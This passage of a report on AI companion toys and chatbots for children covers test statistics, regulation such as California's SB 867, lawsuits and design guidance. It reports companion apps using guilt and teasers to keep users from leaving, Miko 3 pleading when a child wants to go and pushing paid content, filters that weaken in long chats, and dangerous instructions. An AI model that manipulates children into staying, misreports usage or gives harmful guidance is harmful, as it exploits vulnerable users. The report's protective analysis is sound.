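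Miko 3 also rewarded daily use with "gems" that children could exchange for stickers. Paying subscribers could set a daily time limit through the app's parental controls, but the limit applied only to part of the phone app. When PIRG set a 30-minute limit, the robot kept running past it. The app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when testers had used the robot for more than an hour.

### What 300 clean replies prove

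Suppose a tester asks a toy 300 separate questions and every answer is acceptable. If the toy fails at a true rate p, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The highest failure rate compatible with the clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

Dividing three by the number of clean replies gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 clean replies, the toy may still fail about 1% of the time. At that rate, a child who has 50 exchanges a day would meet one failure every two days on average. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 300 questions can't establish that.

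| Clean, independent replies | Failure rate that remains possible | Failures for a child with 50 exchanges a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | One every two days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 20 days |
| 55,000 | 0.005% | About one a year |

Even the last row would mean frequent failures for a popular product. If 100,000 children each encountered one failure a year, the toy would fail about 270 times a day.

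In a long conversation, the assumption that a toy's answers are independent fails, because each answer depends partly on the ones before it. Once the conversation has moved to an unsuitable subject, more unsuitable answers are likely to follow.

If the 300 clean replies came from ten conversations of 30 replies each, they would not rule out a 26% chance of any such conversation going wrong, because 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26. At that rate, only about 1% of replies would be bad if failures were scattered at random, but 13% could be bad if a conversation that went wrong stayed wrong for half its length.

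Asking only opening questions is a worse problem, because a toy whose filter always holds for five minutes but often fails after half an hour would pass every time. Kumma was close to this in 2025, since it was much more guarded in short exchanges than in long ones. OpenAI, whose model Kumma was using, had said in August of that year that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

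The remedy is to count whole conversations as long as the ones children have. To show with 95% confidence that no more than about one hour-long conversation in 100 goes wrong, a tester would need 300 conversations without a failure. That would take 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks, for a single toy. A company could automate much of this by using another language model to simulate the child, although the simulation would miss some of what real children do.

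Miko 3 is a partial exception. In PIRG's tests it normally retained nothing from one question to the next, and it could not recall a tester's favourite colour one question later. This makes it a less engaging companion, but because each answer is nearly independent of the last, a long conversation is unlikely to weaken its filters.

A clean test result also applies only to the version tested. When PIRG switched Kumma from OpenAI's GPT-4o to a model from the French company Mistral, the bear gave especially detailed instructions for lighting a match. A maker could change a toy's answers just as much with an update the family didn't choose.

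### When the company takes the companion away

In December 2024, the American company Embodied told owners of Moxie, its $799 robot companion for children aged five to ten, that it was closing because a funding round had failed. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so it would soon stop talking. Embodied said it couldn't refund most buyers. It gave parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown to their children, and some parents posted videos of their children crying.

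These children still had the robot's body, but it no longer spoke, remembered them or took part in their routines. A child whose imaginary companion disappears can invent a reason or a replacement, as the child who replaced Tompy with a mouse did. Children who owned a Moxie could also have invented a voice for it, but it would not have been the voice they knew. Embodied later released software that let owners run Moxie from a home computer. This helped families who had the technical skill to install it, if the child accepted the revived robot as the same Moxie.

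The videos show how upset some children were when they heard the news. Parents are more likely to film a sobbing child than one who takes the news calmly, so the videos can't show how common the distress was. No study followed the children to see how long it lasted.

Safety measures can take companions away too. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, these users lost access to conversations with characters that many of them had written. The company first limited their chats to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over about four weeks. This gradual ending was at least closer than an abrupt one to the slow fading Winnicott described.

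### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet supporting California's toy law, says the suit alleges that the company used addictive design. It adds that the chatbot could not respond with empathy or the resources he needed when he said he was struggling.

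Character.AI argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him guidance on suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November court filing, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to seek help.

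Both cases concern teenagers who typed to a chatbot, often about serious distress, so they are poor evidence about how a talking bear affects a four-year-old. They are more relevant to judging test results, because safeguards that work in most conversations can still fail in a long one with a desperate user, where failure matters most.

### Suppliers and shops

Toy companies can easily obtain language models whose developers say they aren't for children. *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (Da Costa) reports that PIRG found more than 20 toys using such models in March 2026, and that the major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that its policies require companies using its models to keep minors safe, and that it provides tools for detecting harmful content. Murray and colleagues couldn't establish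 whether toy companies had to use those tools.

American toys must already meet more than 100 safety tests and standards, which cover hazards such as lead, sharp edges and small parts. Independent laboratories check that a toy bear's eyes won't come off and choke a child, but these checks weren't designed to catch dangerous things a toy might say, such as telling a child where to find matches.

In late 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the products PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). On November 23, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys likely to be used by under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. The groups and experts had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young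 as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18.

Amazon first replied that outside sellers must obey the law and that it supported efforts to put suitable safeguards in place. Ulanoff (2026) reports in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that by December 3 the company was removing many AI toys and introducing stricter checks. Amazon can act much faster than a legislature, but it can also reverse its decision after Christmas.

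### California's four-year pause

California's Senate Bill 867, written by state senator Steve Padilla, prohibits anyone from making or selling a toy that contains a companion chatbot, or offering one to shops. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 10, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026). The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) lists it as a non-urgent bill, so under California's usual rule it takes effect the following January 1, in 2027. It expires on January 1, 2031.

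Legislators changed the age limit as the bill progressed. The draft from Senator Steve Padilla's office (2025) covered toys for children of 12 and under. The Senate unanimously passed a version covering toys for under-18s, according to the Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update*. The final limit is under 16, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, a release from Padilla's office. The Assembly approved the bill by 74 votes to 1.

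The ban's scope depends on what counts as a companion chatbot. According to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), the term covers AI that talks much as a person does, adapts to the user and can sustain a relationship across conversations. A toy that reads stories and keeps no memory of the child afterwards might not qualify. The maker of a toy that retains as little as Miko 3 could try that argument, but would have trouble reconciling it with packaging that calls the child "best buddy". The law may therefore encourage companies to sell talking toys with no memory of past conversations.

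The prohibition covers making and trading toys, so families can keep the ones they have. The toys will keep talking only while their makers run the servers, and a company that can no longer sell in California may have less reason to keep them running. The Senate Appropriations Committee expects civil lawsuits under the law, in which people could seek court orders, damages and legal costs (*SB 867 (Padilla)*, 2026).

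Two other California laws regulate companion chatbots more generally, including those on phones.

| California law | Signed | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | October 2025 | Requires a plan for preventing suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services; requires reminders to known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |
| SB 867 | September 2026 | Pauses the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for under-16s until 2031 |
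| SB 1119 | September 2026 | Sets time limits for minors; requires safety plans, mental health resources and alerts to parents about threats of self-harm |

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported SB 1119, which is named after Adam Raine and could make companies liable if they fail to act. The alerts could save a life, but they also mean that a child can't count on complete secrecy with a chatbot, as they always can with an invisible friend.

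### Rules elsewhere

No federal law treats AI toys as a separate category. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, and PIRG found in 2025 that Kumma would start talking without that consent. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. The following month, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for all minors. Unlike California's pause on toys, the bill would cover the apps that teenagers use.

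The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A toy that pleads with a small child not to leave might break that rule, but the likelihood of significant harm would be hard to prove with the existing evidence. The act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, which it may not be to a three-year-old even if it is to a parent. A new European toy safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health as well as physical dangers.

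China's internet regulator addressed emotional companionship more directly in draft rules published in December 2025. They required services to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services also had to provide an easy way to exit and not obstruct users who wanted to leave. Under the draft, a regulator would not have to prove harm before objecting to a toy that talked a child out of leaving.

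### The case against a ban

In its comment *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), the Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, shares the aim of protecting minors but calls the law too broad. It objects that the ban applies regardless of a maker's safety measures, so companies gain nothing by adopting them. It also argues that the ban would deny children technology that might benefit them and discourage the investment needed to make it safer.

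Kumma's improvement supports this objection, because a law that only required toys to pass repeated tests might have allowed the 2026 version and blocked Alilo's bunny. Children might also lose some benefits. PIRG itself cites a study in which a chatbot improved results in primary-school English classes for speakers of other languages, and in Ying Xu's experiment a conversational agent's questions helped young children understand a storybook. But neither benefit depended on the machine being a child's best friend, and researchers quoted by PIRG call for systems designed for particular lessons instead of general chatbots like those in today's toys.

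Supporters of a ban doubt that companies will make the toys safe on their own. "We cannot rely on corporations to make decisions on the safety of products", one advocate argued in Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026), which reports calls for other states to ban the toys. Alilo's second failure illustrates the problem. Many supporters also object to the friendship itself, which a content test wouldn't address. Even a bear that gave 55,000 appropriate replies could leave a child with less reason to invent replies of her own.

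The case for the ban is weaker where it treats the toy as the problem. Children Now's fact sheet cites Sewell Setzer's death, but Sewell used an app, which SB 867 doesn't cover. A six-year-old in California who can't have a talking bear in 2027 may still be able to use a parent's tablet to talk to a chatbot with much the same language model.

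## The character an AI companion for children should have

Somebody writes the character of every AI toy, even if the description is only a few lines long. A ban can keep AI toys out of Californian shops, but it doesn't help the people writing characters for toys sold elsewhere or for the chatbot on a parent's tablet. Much of the advice available to them is inferred from short studies, because nobody has given children the same toy with two different characters and watched them play for weeks.

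### Leaving the child room to invent

A good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", according to Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026), which adds that AI toys often break this rule. The percentages are a rule of thumb, not a measurement, so a designer applying the rule would have to decide what to count.

Word counts are a misleading measure of how much a child contributes to pretend play with an AI toy. In one of the most playful exchanges Xiao and colleagues recorded, a child at the summer school ordered a burger from a toy shark. The printed excerpt has 16 words from the child (25%) and 48 from the toy (75%). But the child introduced the shark's job, the burger order and the question of whether the shark was off work, while the toy added a joke, an invitation to play outside and a boss counting his treasure. Counting who introduced each idea brings the split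 closer to even, though still far from 90 to 10.

Oh and colleagues conclude from their interviews with parents that an AI should offer brief prompts and let the child lead. They argue that the child has less reason to imagine what comes next if the AI supplies a whole storyline at every pause. The experiment with the robot dog AIBO is consistent with this, since children brought a stuffed dog to life about ten times as often as the robot.

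An AI companion can take over the part of pretend play that the child was supposed to do, much as an AI tutor can with schoolwork. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a report on teenagers and human-like chatbots, describes a field experiment in which high school students practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor. Students whose tutor was much like ordinary ChatGPT did better during practice but worse once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints reduced this harm. The comparison is loose because pretend play has no right answers.

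Some children do need prompting, though. In the 1993 study of imaginary companions, most of the children without one just stacked their blocks. A toy that answers every remark with "What do you think?" gives such a child no ideas to build on, and would annoy most others. It would do better to add one small detail and stop. If a girl says that she and her bear are in a boat, the bear can say "I hear splashing" and let her decide whether it's a shark or her brother. It should then stay quiet until she speaks.

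### Pretending, and stopping when asked

When a three-year-old offered the AI toy Gabbo an imaginary present, the toy said it couldn't open the present. A better reply would be "For me? Thank you! You open it and tell me what's inside." This accepts the present, gives the child the fun of unwrapping it and lets her decide what it is. It also suits a toy with no hands and no view of the room. If she insists that the toy open it, the toy can make a tearing noise and ask again what's inside.

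The best evidence for joining in a child's pretending comes from Arietta Slade's study of mothers who did so with their toddlers, not from studies of AI companions. Dangol and colleagues also recommend toys that can handle ambiguity and let children reinterpret things, after watching Curio's toys steer children back to scripted activities.

A toy that pretends well can leave a child unsure when it has stopped pretending. If she asks, "Are you really stuck in there?", she might be playing a rescue game, or she might be worried because she thinks something lives inside the toy. The toy can't see whether she is grinning. Words like "really" and "for real" suggest that she is asking sincerely, and so does repeating the question, but neither clue is reliable.

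When a child's words could be either pretend or serious, the toy can ask, "In the game, or for real?" A three-year-old may not be able to answer, and then the plain truth is safer, because she can restart an interrupted game more easily than she can get rid of a false belief. But a toy that stopped the game at every ambiguous remark would repeat Gabbo's mistake, so a maker should test both for needless interruptions and for false beliefs.

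### Warmth without love

An AI companion should not tell a child that it loves her, because nobody has shown that a language model can love a child and she has no way of checking. Saying that it needs her is worse, because it makes her responsible for the toy. Most children who heard the robot Robovie plead not to go into a closet later credited it with feelings. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a four-week study in which adults using a more relational AI showed growing signs of attachment and came to see it as a companion and as more conscious. Children may react differently, but there is little reason to expect them to be more sceptical.

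A toy can be warm by paying attention, without making any claim about what it feels. It can ask about the wobbly tooth a boy mentioned yesterday, or tell him which part of his story was funny.

When a five-year-old girl told Gabbo that she loved it, the toy reminded her about guidelines. It could have said, "That's a lovely thing to say. Big hug!" This reply welcomes her affection and offers a hug, which soft toys have always been good for. It doesn't claim that the toy loves her or lecture her about computers when she hasn't asked. If she then asks, "Do you love me?", the toy should answer, "I'm a toy, so I can't feel love. You can still love me, though."

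Parents might find it stingy for an AI toy never to tell a child that it loves her, since nobody objects when she imagines her teddy bear saying so. But she makes up the bear's words herself, so she is in a position to know where they came from. An AI toy can still talk about love inside a story. If she makes it a dragon that loves a princess, the dragon can say so. This gets harder when she is playing the princess, because the dragon would then be saying it to her, but it could give her its treasure instead.

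### Disagreement and insults

Because playmates argue, a companion that never does may be poor practice for dealing with them. In *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, a UNICEF interview, Firmino and Vosloo (2025) say that unconditional acceptance can get in the way of important life skills, because real relationships involve frustration and other people's views. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* makes a similar point about pre-schoolers, whose classmates "do not comply as readily" as a toy.

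Neugnot-Cerioli suggests that friction might help teenagers because a friend's unexpected reaction prompts them to revise an assumption or behave differently next time. A companion that always agrees provides few such reactions.

There is hardly any direct evidence on toys that disagree. The toys in Washington responded to insults by agreeing, apologizing or changing the subject, and never objected. But one exchange from the summer school suggests that disagreement needn't spoil the fun. A child said that the caterpillar in *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* ate two pears on Wednesday, and the toy corrected the day to Tuesday. The child later tried the same mistake again, then claimed that the caterpillar had eaten nachos, and kept pressing after the toy rejected that too.

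Objecting to an insult takes more care than correcting a fact. If the toy says that the insult hurt, it claims to have a feeling, may frighten a small child and, in Winnicott's terms, retaliates. It can avoid this by objecting to the word without mentioning itself.

When a child says "You're dumb", the toy might answer, "I do get things wrong. 'Dumb' is a mean word, though. Which bit did I mess up?" Admitting the fault is fair, since some of the children in Washington were annoyed because their toys didn't work. The toy calls the word mean without claiming to be hurt. Its question gives the child an easy way back into the game without rewarding the insult, as a compliment would.

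If the insults continue, the toy can say it will wait, then go quiet. When the child next says something ordinary, it should answer in its usual voice and not mention the insults, because that would seem like sulking. In a pirate game, "you're dumb" may be part of the story, and the toy should reply in character, with something like "Says the captain who lost his own ship!"

The toy can disagree with a child about facts and object to cheating at a board game, but it should not correct what she makes up. For example, it can tell her that the caterpillar in *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* eats pears on Tuesday, but if the caterpillar in her own story eats nachos, the toy should accept that.

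### A steady character that the child can change

Xiao and colleagues use the term "interactional commitments" for things a child has settled about a toy and expects it to stick to. They distinguish remembering a fact from staying in character. A toy may have the name Mia stored in memory and still not behave like Mia. Most of the clashes they found between a child's expectations and a toy's behavior involved this kind of continuity.

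Imaginary companions are much less consistent than an AI companion should be, but the child controls how they change. A toy that never changed would be dull. Xiao and colleagues argue for characters that develop coherently and don't drift without explanation. A shy bear could grow braver over a month of adventures with a child, but it shouldn't turn brash overnight because the maker replaced the model. When a child corrects the bear about its name, it should say something like "Right, I'm Will", and promise to remember the correction only if the system has saved it.

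Letting the child set the character gives back some of the authorship that a talking toy takes away. It may also make her fonder of the toy. Xiao and colleagues cite research on the "IKEA effect", in which young children valued things they had made more than equivalent things made by someone else. Customisation may therefore keep her from getting bored with the toy, but it may also make the toy harder for her to give up.

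Another objection is that a child might ask for a toy that agrees with everything and calls her its best friend. This is likely, since children asked for warmth in about two-thirds of the summer-school designs, and some asked their toys to be best friends. Her control therefore needs limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models behave, sets out a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions, and a toy could have a simple version. The child would decide the character's name, tastes and temper, and everything that happens in the story. Her parents would decide which subjects are off limits. Nobody, including the toy's maker, could have it tell her in earnest that it was alive.

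Children should also be able to change the character easily, by talking to it. The summer-school children mostly corrected their toys this way, and a four-year-old can't read a settings page. If a child tells the bear "From now on you're grumpy", it should become grumpy and still be grumpy the next day. A grumpy bear would be closer to the difficult companions that children invent for themselves than the cheerful characters in the shops are.

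### Cold machine or warm friend

A chatbot that talks like a friend seems to appeal most to children who may have fewer people to turn to. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one. In a British survey cited by Neugnot-Cerioli, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Among vulnerable children, meaning those with special educational needs or a condition requiring professional help, 50% said so.

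A flatly mechanical voice also causes problems. Gabbo's literal answers ended games. The transparent chatbot in Kim's experiment answered an upset student with research on teamwork, and few people of any age would want to confide in a chatbot that responds that way.

This conflict may be less severe than it looks, because a companion can be warm without claiming a relationship. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a two-day workshop at which people from AI companies and specialists in child development wrote several replies to the same message. In one example, a teenager had fought with a best friend who was jealous of other friendships. The restrained reply suggested what to say to the friend and recommended talking to a trusted adult if that didn't work. The more intense reply offered sympathy, claimed that the chatbot had been through jealousy "at your age" and promised "I'm here with you" before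 giving similar advice on talking things through.

The shared past is a lie, and a developer could remove both it and the promise without making the chatbot's advice less useful. But the restrained reply goes straight to advice without mentioning how miserable it is to fight with a best friend. A sentence saying so would make the reply warmer without inventing a past. Nobody seems to have tested whether teenagers would like that version as much as the one that claims to care.

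Some children would probably leave an honest companion that won't say "I love you" for an app that will. Writing the companion's character well can't remove this part of the conflict between honesty and appeal, which is one reason people disagree about whether children should have AI companions at all.

### Three positions

Some critics think young children shouldn't have a companion character at all. Franz and Linn, in *AI Under 6*, argue against AI aimed at children under six. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, wants early childhood to be "distinctly human-raised" and warns of children who "attach to machines more easily than one another". The senators behind the GUARD Act would go further and ban AI companions for all minors.

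NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026) explains that Suskind's argument draws on psychologist Patricia Kuhl's "social gate" hypothesis. Babies learn language much better from a person in the room than from a screen, and Kuhl proposed that social interaction opens a gate to learning. Suskind thinks AI can open this gate where television couldn't, which would make it both a powerful teacher and a dangerous substitute for people. We can't tell from the hypothesis which effect would be larger. Suskind accepts that an interactive tutor might help some children, so the objection is mainly to machines that replace human company.

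It would also be hard to build a talking toy with no character. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that adolescents will relate to these systems socially whether or not developers intend it, and small children give personalities even to toys that can't speak. If a company sold a bear that only read stories, many children would soon decide what the bear was like. That would be fine, because they would have invented the character themselves.

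A middle position would allow an openly artificial play partner that pretends freely but doesn't claim a real bond. Neugnot-Cerioli comes closest to this, favouring AI with a clear purpose and few human-like cues, but writes about teenagers. Several parents interviewed by Oh and colleagues wanted something similar for younger children, with limits on how realistic the character was and what it talked about. No one has tested such a toy, however. It also relies on the child keeping two ideas in mind, for example that a toy bear is scared and that it is a machine. Children manage this with silent toys, but it may be harder with a toy that can argue back.

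Companies mostly sell the third option, a warm friend with safeguards. Miko's packaging calls the child "best buddy", and Curio says it filters conversations and monitors its toys. Franz and Linn quote one of Curio's testers, a parent who was delighted that their son was "already calling it 'my friend.'" Nearly one in five American parents told pollsters they wanted AI toys to act as friends. The most serious argument for this option is that it could help children who have nobody to talk to. UNICEF's *Beyond algorithms* accepts that AI companionship could help children who lack consistent guidance or struggle with social anxiety, but warns that the AI's tendency to flatter can reinforce unhealthy behaviour.

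A toy can pass every test for bad language and still tell a lonely boy each evening that he is its favourite person. Content filters do nothing to prevent this, and he may have fewer friends than other children to compare the toy with.

The openly artificial partner looks like the best choice for school-age children, because it keeps what seems useful in play and drops the claims that no one can justify. For children under about five, the cautious position is stronger. The benefits measured at that age came from questions about a story, not from friendship, and the youngest children are the least able to challenge what a toy says about itself. But companies already sell these toys to three-year-olds, so someone still has to decide how the toys should speak.

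### What published guidance asks for

The third version of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, published in 2025, lists ten broad requirements, such as transparency and support for children's development, and includes new material on AI companions. Firmino and Vosloo published more specific recommendations while UNICEF was preparing it. They say that chatbots should "transparently and explicitly disclose that they are not humans", and that developers should never intentionally design them to create emotional dependency.

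Both phrases are poorly suited to toys. A plush rocket is plainly not a human, so the disclosure tells a child little. She may instead wonder whether the rocket has feelings. The word "intentionally" leaves a bigger gap. A company could make a toy that children can't bear to put down and say, perhaps truthfully, that it had only meant to make a popular one.

OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The company says that under its updated rules, ChatGPT should avoid romantic wording and shouldn't encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. A company spokesperson added that ChatGPT "shouldn't call itself a friend", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. These rules are about what the chatbot says, so outsiders can check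 whether it follows them by reading its replies. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model.

The rule about feelings, if applied strictly to a toy, would forbid a bear that is afraid of the dark. The rule makes more sense for play if it covers what the toy says about itself in earnest, but not what it says as a character. OpenAI also limits personalization to things like accent colours and different voices. That may suit a homework helper, but it would give a child almost no say in who her bear is.

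OpenAI reported in December 2025 that the American Psychological Association had reviewed an early draft of its rules for under-18s. The association's health advisory that year called for healthy boundaries in simulated human relationships. This is sensible, but a developer has to work out where the boundary lies, and a company selling a "best buddy" would presumably say its toy already has healthy boundaries.

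The most detailed of these rules protect teenagers who type to a chatbot. Only general principles cover three-year-olds with talking teddy bears, although these children are much less likely to know what they are talking to. Toy companies could adopt OpenAI's wording now. Governments have been slow to write their own rules, and UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) notes that few jurisdictions have adopted measures specifically for chatbots.

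### "Are you alive?"

Children treat being alive and having feelings as different questions. In the AIBO study, far more children thought the robot dog had mental states than thought it was alive. A toy should also treat the two questions separately. It can say without hesitation that it isn't alive in the way a child or a cat is. Philosophers and scientists still argue about whether a computer program could ever feel anything, but that doesn't justify a toy telling a child that it feels sad.

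A maker could have the toy deny everything, admit some uncertainty or answer in character. How well each works probably depends on the child's age, but this is an inference, and no study has compared the three.

| Answer | Age four | Age eight | Age thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat denial:** "No, I'm a toy with a computer inside, and I don't have feelings." | Short and clear, but may end a game | Good, if the toy can also explain how it talks | Clear, but may sound like a company's script |
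| **Admitted uncertainty:** "I'm not alive. People disagree about whether programs could feel things." | Confusing, because "maybe" can sound like "yes" | Interesting to some children, a muddle to others | The most accurate, but a lonely teenager may hear a hint |
| **In character:** "Of course I'm alive! I'm a bear, and I'm hungry." | Fine in a game, misleading in earnest | Usually an obvious joke | Fine in a story the teenager set up, risky in a long private chat |

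When a four-year-old asks in earnest whether her toy companion is alive, the best answer is to say no and then invite her to pretend, such as "No, I'm a toy, and a computer makes my voice. Shall Bear be alive in our game?" This tells her the truth and lets her carry on playing. Dodging the question would leave her to guess.

An eight-year-old can understand a reason, so if asked whether it has feelings, the toy might say, "No. I'm a program that learned to talk from lots of people's writing, so I can sound as if I have feelings." Children of this age are already curious about where a toy's words come from. Xiao and colleagues suggest encouraging them to ask whether they told the toy something or it made it up, and an answer like this can help them begin.

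With a thirteen-year-old, the toy or app can mention that people still argue about whether programs could feel anything, provided it doesn't offer itself as evidence. It could add that it isn't alive and that its own word on the question is worth little because it learned to talk from people who do have feelings. This stays close to OpenAI's rule, since the chatbot reports other people's doubt without hinting at an inner life. A company worried about lonely users might still prefer a flat denial of feelings, which is harder to misread.

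Many teenagers can think "I know it's not a person" and "it feels like someone" at the same time, as Neugnot-Cerioli notes. One honest answer about whether the companion is a person therefore won't settle the question for good. The companion has to give the same answer during an emotional late-night conversation as it gave when the teenager first set it up.

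## Limits and refusals an AI companion for children should have

A talking bear can have a kind, honest character and still keep a child up past bedtime, store what she said about her father, or tell her where the matches are. Its maker must also decide when it stops talking, what it remembers, what it refuses, and what it reports to an adult. Only a few of these limits rest on good evidence. The rest are precautions, though some have so few drawbacks that there is no reason to wait for proof.

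### Stopping the first time

The best evidence concerns how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular apps, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something it hadn't yet revealed.

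The team then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults and found that they increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the replies also made them more inclined to give up the app.

Applying this to children is a precaution, but a child loses nothing when a toy accepts a goodbye, because they can always start again. Murray and colleagues report that when one of PIRG's testers asked Miko 3 "Can I go now?", the toy looked scared, put its hands to its face and proposed another activity. A better answer is "Bye! Have fun." In a pirate game, the toy can say "Farewell, Captain!", which works whether the child is pretending to leave the ship or actually leaving the room.

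The toy should stop at any ordinary phrase that means stop, such as "go to bed" or "shush", and have an off switch that a small child can work. It also has to recognise when a child has finished without saying so. De Freitas and colleagues looked at three sets of real chatbot conversations and found a goodbye in only 12% to 23% of them. A four-year-old who wanders off won't announce it either, so a toy that gets no answer should stay quiet until the child speaks again.

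There is no good evidence for a particular daily limit. The break reminders in California's law and China's draft rules come after two or three hours, far too late for a small child. Parents can choose a time, and the toy can lead up to it within the game by saying "One more island, then the boat goes home."

After bedtime, the companion should not start stories or ask questions. If a child wakes up frightened and talks to it, one quiet sentence and a suggestion to call a parent seem kinder than silence from a toy that was chatting earlier that evening.

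### What to remember and what to forget

A toy needs to remember its own name and how far the boat has sailed much more than it needs to remember that a child wets the bed. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), a commentary in Psychiatric Times that doesn't measure the effect, argues that memory deepens emotional dependence because a system that knows someone's history seems to understand them without explanation. But the children at the American summer school were clearly bothered when their toys forgot who they were, so a toy with no memory would also be a poor companion.

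The retention formula in Gupta and Hsu's companion toy could keep a child's worry in memory for too long. Suppose a child was afraid of dogs in March, and the program has used this memory nine times since. The memory's strength is now 10, so after a week without use it still scores e^(−7/10) ≈ 0.50, compared with e^(−7) ≈ 0.001 for a memory the program has never used. Each time the toy asks about dogs, it strengthens the memory, even if the child is no longer afraid. Facts about fears, health and family should therefore expire on a fixed date, however often the program has used them.

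If a child says "Forget that", the toy should delete the memory before saying that it has forgotten, and it shouldn't say so if the company keeps a copy. Parents also need a way to erase everything. The toy's character can be stored separately from the conversations, as on the website Xiao and colleagues built, which kept earlier versions of each toy's settings. A child who regretted making her bear grumpy could then restore its earlier character.

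A company can reasonably charge for new stories, but not for remembering a child's friends. The child supplied their names herself, and if a parent stopped paying, she would think the parent had made the companion forget them.

### Roles and sales pitches to turn down

A toy can play a cross mother in a game of families, but it shouldn't act as a parent in real life. If a child asks whether she can go outside, it should send her to an adult. It shouldn't act as a therapist either, because it can't see her and no professional is responsible for what happens next. It can still say that something sounds hard and help her find words for telling someone.

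An AI companion should never be a romantic partner to anyone under 18, even in role play. Teenagers have complained about characters that started romances uninvited, which supports this limit, though some teenagers want romantic characters. A teenager could still write a story in which two characters fall in love, as long as the companion doesn't court the teenager.

An AI companion also shouldn't present itself as a child's only friend or compete with her other friends. If she tells her AI teddy bear that she would rather stay with it than go to a party, it can say, "There will be cake at the party, and I'll be here on the shelf when you get back."

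Sales talk from a toy should be easy to rule out because it adds nothing to children's play, although no experiment has measured how it affects them. After each exchange, Miko 3 showed four suggestions on its screen, and the fourth was sometimes for paid content, such as "Please open Disney Stories", whether or not the family subscribed. Murray and colleagues point out that a frustrated child could then ask a parent to pay. A toy should never mention a price, a subscription or another product to a child, reward her for daily use or send messages asking her to come back. The company can write to her parents instead.

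### A secret told to a toy

A child can tell a stuffed bear that she broke a vase without anyone else knowing, but if she tells an AI toy, several companies may handle her words before she gets an answer. Curio says it turns recordings into text, promptly deletes the audio and keeps transcripts for 90 days. Murray and colleagues think the recordings probably leave the toy before Curio deletes them, because Curio uses another company's speech-to-text service.

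Adults can also read transcripts of the children's conversations. Dangol and colleagues took some of their data from the logs in Curio's phone app. The parents had consented and the children had agreed to take part, but a child playing at home may not know that such a log exists.

Children are likely to confide in a toy. At least half of the children who met the robot Robovie said they could trust it with a secret. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, warned of toys "engendering false trust and friendship", according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

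A toy's promise of complete secrecy is probably false, and it could be dangerous. Adults who hurt children often tell them to keep it secret, and a toy that praises secret-keeping would make it easier for those adults to keep children silent.

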